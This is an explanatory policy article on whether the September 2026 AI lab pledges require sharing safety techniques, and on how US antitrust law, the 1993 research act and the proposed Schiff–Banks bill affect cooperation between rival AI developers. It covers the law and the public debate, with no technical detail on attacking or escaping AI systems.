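### Do the September 2026 pledges require anyone to share?

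When Amodei called for pacing the frontier, the first step he proposed was placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Holland & Knight describes the evaluators as having continuous, employee-like access to a company's internal systems, training processes and safety practices. Anthropic committed to this step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

The evaluators would see safety techniques that a company hasn't published, but their job is to check the company, not to pass its methods to rivals. A group that worked inside several companies would learn which methods work best. It might be able to tell a company that its safeguards lag behind the industry without explaining how others do better, and the company would then know that a better method exists. The evaluators' contracts would determine whether they could say even this.

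At the end of September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these requires a company to share safety techniques with competitors. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

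Both pledges could still help indirectly. If an auditor or evaluator can confirm that a rival uses a technique, a company can decide whether to share another based on how the rival used the last one.

### Why competition law is wary of cooperation between rivals

The most important American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output as illegal in themselves (*per se*), usually without considering the companies' reasons. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

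The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state governments, competitors and customers can all bring antitrust cases. Successful private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. A promise from one federal agency not to sue therefore gives only partial protection.

Felstead applies these rules to several kinds of cooperation on AI safety.

| What the companies do | Probable treatment in the United States |
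|---|---|
| Test each other's models or exchange safety benchmarks and accident reports | Rule of reason, and probably lawful |
| Tell each other planned prices or release dates | Risky, because it makes it easier to coordinate |
| Agree that one will serve businesses and the other consumers | Illegal in itself |
| One company pauses on its own initiative | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
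| Sign a contract to pause if a model fails a danger test | Considerable risk that a court would find it illegal in itself |
| Each promises a common auditor to pause if any company's model fails | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests would help |
| All pause because a law requires it | Lawful |

Pooling safety research improves what each company can offer its customers, while a joint pause withholds products from them. Antitrust law gives little weight to the fact that both might prevent a catastrophe. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price because it thought low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court did not allow the society to defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

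The argument that rivalry pushes developers to cut corners may be correct as economics and still fail in court. Developers don't need it to defend sharing a technique, since they can argue that customers will get safer products sooner.

OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter to stop competing with a rival close to AGI and to help it. If OpenAI only stopped competing, Felstead thinks the law would probably treat that as its own decision. But the rival would have to consent to the help, so the two companies might then have an agreement to restrict output.

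### Does fear of lawsuits keep companies quiet?

Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most safety cooperation, and that uncertainty discourages it more than the rules do. Until December 2024, companies could consult the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. These set out "safety zones" for partners with no more than 20% of a market, or for joint research when at least three independent rivals were doing comparable work. The zones wouldn't have helped the largest AI developers much, but the guidelines explained how officials would judge other arrangements. The agencies withdrew the guidelines and, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), were still working on a replacement in July 2026.

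According to Just Security, a researcher who finds a flaw that might exist in a rival's model needs a lawyer's approval before contacting the rival, and may be too busy to bother. Getting an opinion from the government often takes months.

The best evidence that AI developers really do fear antitrust law comes from a case where they had a strong commercial motive to cooperate. Chinese developers have been training models on the outputs of American ones to copy their abilities, a practice called distillation. Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that this had helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Yet he said that because of antitrust concerns, the Forum's members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

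Meserole was speaking for companies that would benefit from looser rules, and the article recommends a bill that its authors helped to develop. The article also acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. OpenAI told reporters in September that it didn't need an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. Fear of breaking the law probably hinders some exchanges and gives companies an excuse to avoid others.

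Suppose that sharing a technique doesn't change anyone's odds of winning the race but exposes the giver to a lawsuit. By the break-even calculation, sharing is still worthwhile if the expected legal cost is below a fraction 1 − exp(−d) of the giver's payoff, where d is the hazard removed. For a company that expects a payoff of $500 billion, a technique that removes 0.2 would justify about $90 billion in expected legal costs. A warning that removes 0.0001 would justify only $50 million, and a large antitrust case could cost more than that. Legal uncertainty should therefore most discourage small, frequent warnings, which are mainly what the Forum's channel carries. In practice it may also stop bigger exchanges, because a company's lawyers are blamed for lawsuits but get no credit for helping to prevent a catastrophe.

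### Protections that exist and protections that companies want

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already protects some joint research. If companies sign a research contract and notify the government, courts must judge the work under the rule of reason, and a plaintiff that wins can collect only its actual losses. Felstead thinks joint work on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) or on benchmarks would probably qualify. But the law doesn't cover agreements that restrict output, and he suggests amending it to allow short pauses that outsiders can review. The law also requires a formal contract, so it doesn't suit a researcher who wants to warn a rival the same day.

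Cybersecurity offers a precedent for sharing information faster. Companies were once reluctant to tell competitors about hacking threats, so in 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law shouldn't prevent this kind of sharing. Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that the 2014 statement is a useful model for sharing technical threats and flaws, but doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate release dates or the pace of development.

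The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would extend the cybersecurity approach to AI. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. It would let companies exchange information or assistance to address listed dangers, including theft by hostile states, help with weapons, and AI that people can no longer oversee or shut down. "Assistance" includes software, data and staff, so the bill covers safety techniques as well as warnings. A company could lend engineers to a rival, which is how nuclear laboratories passed on methods too complex to write down.

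The protection comes with conditions:

- The companies must prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce the listed dangers. Other purposes may make up only an insubstantial part of what they do.
- A company that receives help must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses.
- Companies that want to delay a model together must first tell the Justice Department in writing which danger they are addressing and how far the restriction goes. The department would have to keep the notice from the public.
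- The Attorney General can ask a court to stop cooperation that is likely to increase the listed dangers overall, even if the companies meant well.

The last condition would let a court consider whether sharing might backfire, for example by encouraging a rival to release a more dangerous system. The first two would make dual-use techniques hard to share under the bill. A filter that blocks questions about weapons has few other uses, but a company that receives a better way to train on human feedback can hardly stop it from improving its products. The bill would therefore mainly help developers share pure safety techniques, which they also lose least by sharing, and it would not require them to share anything.

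### Who objects to an exemption?

Amodei asked for a waiver that would let competing laboratories go beyond exchanging findings and discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests and compared them to digging a moat, a barrier that keeps new competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse. Some smaller technology companies have also questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest ones, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

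Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate work on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in September, offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern. These assurances don't bind private plaintiffs. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), a new lawsuit accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress, but it doesn't concern the exchange of safety methods.

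In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published unattributed views from a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help. One pointed out that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because officials can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

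The objections are much stronger against joint limits on pace than against sharing techniques. An agreement to slow down could protect the leaders' profits whether or not it made anyone safer. A shared technique could shut out newcomers only if the leaders kept it among themselves, and they would then lose the benefit of making outsiders safer. For sharing alone, guidance like the 2014 statement would probably remove much of the uncertainty, and a narrow law would add protection against private lawsuits.

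A person familiar with the matter said in September that senators had included the Schiff–Banks proposal in the annual defence bill, but NDTV Profit reported that any AI proposal had a slim chance of passing before the end of the year.
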